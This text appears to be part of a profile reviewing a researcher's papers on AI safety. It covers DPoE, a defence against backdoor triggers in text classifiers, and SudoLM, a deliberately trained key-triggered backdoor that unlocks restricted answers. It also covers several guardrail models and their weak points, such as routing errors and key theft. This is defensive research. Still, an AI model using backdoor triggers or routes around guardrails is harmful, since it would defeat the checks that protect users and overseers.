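A backdoor resembles the prediction shortcuts in Chen's earlier work, except that someone inserts it deliberately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this similarity to build a defence called DPoE ("denoised product of experts"), which they described in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. The paper appeared at NAACL in 2024.

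Linking the trigger "cf" to a label is easier than understanding a post, so even a small model learns the link quickly. DPoE trains a main model together with a small one made from the first few layers of the same kind of network. The small model tends to learn the backdoor while the main model learns the rest, and only the main model is used after training.

During training, this formula combines their predictions:

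p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

Here p is the main model's probabilities for the possible labels, b is the small model's, and β is the small model's weight. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. When β is 1, the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the products.

Suppose a hateful post contains the trigger "cf" and is falsely labelled "harmless". In this example, with invented numbers, the small model has learned the trigger and gives "harmless" a probability of 0.99, while the main model gives it 0.10. The combined probability is about 0.92, which is already close to the false label, so training barely changes the main model. Trained alone, the main model would have made a large error on this post, and training would have pushed it towards learning the trigger. On an ordinary post the small model is less certain, so the combined prediction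 depends more on the main model.

The denoising step deals with the false labels. In ordinary research on shortcuts, the label is usually correct even if the model reaches it for a bad reason. A backdoor attacker changes the labels too, and in some of these experiments about a fifth of them were wrong. The researchers tried four remedies. One, R-Drop, runs each example through the main model twice with different parts randomly switched off and penalizes the model when its two answers differ, which makes false labels harder to memorize. No single remedy was best in every experiment.

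Most of the tests used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on three classification tasks. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence or a particular grammatical structure. The table shows the results when the attacker mixed all three. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of test inputs with a trigger to which the model gave the attacker's label, and the second is the percentage of normal inputs it classified correctly.

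| Training | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 / 89.6 | 98.9 / 81.0 | 99.9 / 94.1 |
| Best earlier defence in the comparison | 49.6 / 85.3 | 32.9 / 75.4 | 42.9 / 88.3 |
| Two models, no denoising | 28.4 / 89.7 | 6.4 / 81.5 | 9.7 / 89.8 |
| Two models with R-Drop | 12.7 / 89.7 | 5.9 / 83.7 | 10.1 / 90.8 |
| Clean training data | 20.6 / 91.2 | 4.9 / 83.5 | 2.1 / 94.5 |

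Even a model trained on clean data sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. Most of the protection came from pairing the two models. R-Drop helped a lot on film reviews but did not lower the attack's success on news topics.

The method also worked on Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The mixed attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 6.3% on tweets and from 91.9% to 16.3% on film reviews. Accuracy on normal inputs also fell, by about half a point under the mixed attack and by 3.5 points on tweets when the trigger was grammatical, although the paper claims that defence no longer has to reduce accuracy.

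Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks, triggers, languages and models. All the tasks were classification, and the method would need substantial changes to work for models that write text. The defender must also control the training, so anyone who rents a model from another company cannot use the method. A 2025 paper led by Jacky Mo addressed that case by using example answers in the prompt as the defence.

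### SudoLM: a backdoor as a password

Safety training normally makes a model refuse the same requests from everyone, so a doctor who asks about a prescription drug may be refused. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed giving qualified users a secret key that triggers a deliberate backdoor in the model. The name comes from *sudo*, a command that gives users of Unix computers administrator rights.

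The key is a string of ten random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An authorized user puts it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. In training, the model sees a detailed answer and a refusal for each question and learns which to prefer:

| Question | Key | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Not needed | Answer |
| Restricted | Present | Answer |
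| Restricted | Absent | Refusal |

The researchers used an existing method called direct preference optimization. Its loss for one pair of responses is:

L = −log σ(β log [f(w) / f₀(w)] − β log [f(l) / f₀(l)])

The model gives the preferred response a probability of f(w) and the other response f(l). A frozen copy of the model from before this training gives them f₀(w) and f₀(l). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the copy does. When a restricted question comes with the key, the model computes these probabilities with the key in its input, so it learns to connect the key with answering.

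The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 2 and one of Llama 3. In the first test, the restricted subject was medicine, and the data were about 7,300 exchanges from an online forum where patients asked doctors questions. The models answered or refused correctly at least 99.7% of the time. GPT-4 graded the medical answers, and Llama 3 scored 92.5 with the key, compared with 91.8 after ordinary training on the same material. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9, but ordinary training also lowered it, to 64.3.

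The second test used facts about 200 invented authors. The models first memorized the facts and then learned to restrict those about 20 of the authors. They correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 94.8% to 98.1% of the time. A model that answered every question would have scored 90.9%, because only one question in eleven should have been refused.

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that, without the key, Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions, the smaller Llama 2 model about 69, and the larger one about five. These leaks matter more for access control than overall accuracy does. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that, in another test, all three models refused every restricted question when given a wrong key.

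That test used 30 random keys of different lengths. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys, so an attacker would do better to steal a key or find a jailbreak than to guess. Liu and colleagues warn about leaked keys and list two other limits, that the key is fixed and that there are only two levels of access. They also say they tested only one model, but they report results for more than one.

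In his July 2025 research statement, Chen says he wants to develop this approach so that a model follows each user's privileges, as an operating system does.

### ThinkGuard: a guardrail that explains its verdicts

Many guardrails give only a label, such as "unsafe", and no reason for it. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, trained one to write a critique as well. They started with LLaMA Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta with eight billion parameters, and with BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses that people had labelled for safety. Two larger models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, received the examples with their correct labels and wrote explanations. The guardrail then learned to produce both the label and the explanation, with a loss that adds the errors on each:

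L = L_label + L_critique

ThinkGuard gives its verdict first, then the categories of harm, and the critique last. The critique therefore cannot change the verdict, although the paper describes this process as "slow thinking". Any gain in accuracy must come from training, where learning the explanations may help the model draw better distinctions. The order also lets users who need only the verdict save time by skipping the critique.

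The table gives F1 scores on four benchmarks. The middle column is the fairest comparison, since that model had the same extra training without the critiques.

| Benchmark | LLaMA Guard 3 | Extra training, labels only | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| Toxic Chat | 43.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 77.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
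| Average | 64.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 |

ThinkGuard's average is 10.4 points higher than LLaMA Guard 3's, but the labels alone account for 7.9 of those points. The critiques did not help on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, or on OpenAI Moderation. They helped on Toxic Chat and WildGuardMix, which suggests that explanations can make a guardrail more reliable on unfamiliar material.

The size of ThinkGuard's gain on Toxic Chat is uncertain. When the lab retested the models for a later paper, ThinkGuard scored 49.8 and LLaMA Guard 3 scored 37.7, a lead of 12 points instead of 20.

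Wen and colleagues warn that mistakes in poor critiques would carry over to the guardrail, that writing critiques takes extra computing, and that the guardrail may block harmless content.

### Guardrails for agents and other media

An agent can break a rule without writing anything harmful. Buying alcohol on a shopping site is normal, but an employer may forbid it for office purchases. Other violations build up over several steps, as when an agent buys permitted items that together exceed a budget.

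Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) built PolicyGuard to catch such violations. Their paper, *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They collected 733 records of an agent's actions on simulated websites and paired them with 2,195 rules, which GPT-4o drafted and people checked, to make about 60,000 cases for training and testing. People labelled a sample to guide a language model, which then labelled most of the cases.

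PolicyGuard, which has four billion parameters, matched the labels in 90.1% of cases and took 22.5 milliseconds per case. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched 90.5% but took 305 milliseconds. LLaMA Guard 3 matched only 42.5%, less than the roughly 58% it would have matched by always answering "no violation". It was trained to spot harmful content, which evidently does not prepare a guardrail to enforce other rules.

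The labels are imperfect. People who relabelled 287 cases agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, so small differences between the best models mean little.

The researchers also had PolicyGuard check an agent's actions before they took effect, and the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. When PolicyGuard stops a forbidden step, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. PolicyGuard works from written descriptions of clicks and typing, so it can miss information in a page's layout or images. The researchers say it still needs broader tests on coding agents and business software.

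Other groups have since gone further with custom rules. PolicyGuard checks one rule at a time, whereas Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a guardrail on policies with up to 100 rules. At Amazon, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a trained guardrail with putting the policy in the agent's prompt. They report in *AgentPolicyForge* that the guardrail reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% and blocked fewer legitimate actions, which supports using a separate guardrail.

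In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended training with critiques to images, video and audio. Material that is harmless on its own can be worrying in combination, as when the words "I want to fly" accompany a picture of a person on a rooftop. They trained models with three and seven billion parameters on more than 210,000 examples and tested them on 15 benchmarks.

On text, the larger OmniGuard had an average F1 score of 77.2, about the same as a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters. The critiques added 1.2 to 2.1 points over labels alone, depending on the medium, close to ThinkGuard's average gain of 2.5. OmniGuard performed poorly on toxic speech, with a best score of 43.7 on one audio benchmark, although GPT-4o got only 38.7. Zhu and colleagues say that writing critiques slows the system down and that there is little public training data combining several media.

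In May 2026 the lab questioned whether one guardrail should handle every threat. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RouteGuard, which has five small specialist models for areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm. A router reads each conversation and sends it to the relevant specialists, or to none if it looks safe. If the router mistakes a dangerous conversation for a safe one, the conversation gets no further check.

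On sources like those in its training data, RouteGuard was barely better than the best single guardrail at naming the type of violation, with F1 scores of 72.2 and 71.8. On two sources kept out of training, RouteGuard scored 53.0 and the best single guardrail scored 46.4. The design makes new threats easier to cover, since the developer can add a specialist and update the router without retraining the rest. Updating the router still requires some of the old training data. The researchers did not test new languages or media. Another of Chen's 2026 papers is about food safety risks in LLMs.

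### Public statements on AI risk

In the UC Davis profile, from around the time he moved there in late 2023, Chen said his lab was trying to make language models behave properly, but he saw no way to ensure that people use the results well. "Our part is just a small part of the very large picture," he said. SudoLM has the same limit, since a key can't show what an authorized user will do with the answer.

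He was also concerned about privacy. If people used LLMs in healthcare or lawsuits, he said, attacks could expose their private information.

In the January 2025 interview with Penn's Cognitive Computation Group, he called LLM safety particularly important because more and more systems depend on these models. He also said that "academia should collaborate more closely with the industry", because current AI research needs much more computing power and data. His lab already works with Uniphore, a business software company. Uniphore employees co-wrote the PolicyGuard and OmniGuard papers, and the company gave money for PolicyGuard.

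Chen's broadest statement on AI risk is in his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In it, he answers two questions, about why he cares about "AI existential safety" and how his research relates to it. Existential safety means preventing disasters such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The profile is undated but mentions OmniGuard, which came out in December 2025.

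The profile is probably an entry in the institute's directory of researchers interested in this subject. It shows that Chen wants to connect his work with existential safety, but not that the institute employs or funds him.

Chen argues that today's jailbreaks, data leaks and unsafe outputs could become much more serious as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, he writes, "small alignment or security gaps can cascade into large, systemic harms". He wants systems to remain under control and open to inspection as their autonomy grows, and presents his guardrails and automated safety tests as steps towards this goal.

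This is a reasonable case for fixing present weaknesses early. It leaves out how they could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control, and Chen gives no estimate of how likely either is. His experiments do not answer these questions, because they measure how well guardrails work on current models and against known kinds of misuse. A much more capable system might get around a guardrail in ways these tests do not cover.

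In these statements, Chen does not give his views on AI regulation, on when AI might match or surpass people, or on whether companies should pause development. His profile does not mention the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

Chen comes closest to discussing policy in his July 2025 research statement, where he writes that dealing with backdoors is central to the White House's "recent" executive order on AI. President Biden issued that order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chen cites the order to show that his research matters, without saying whether he supports its rules.
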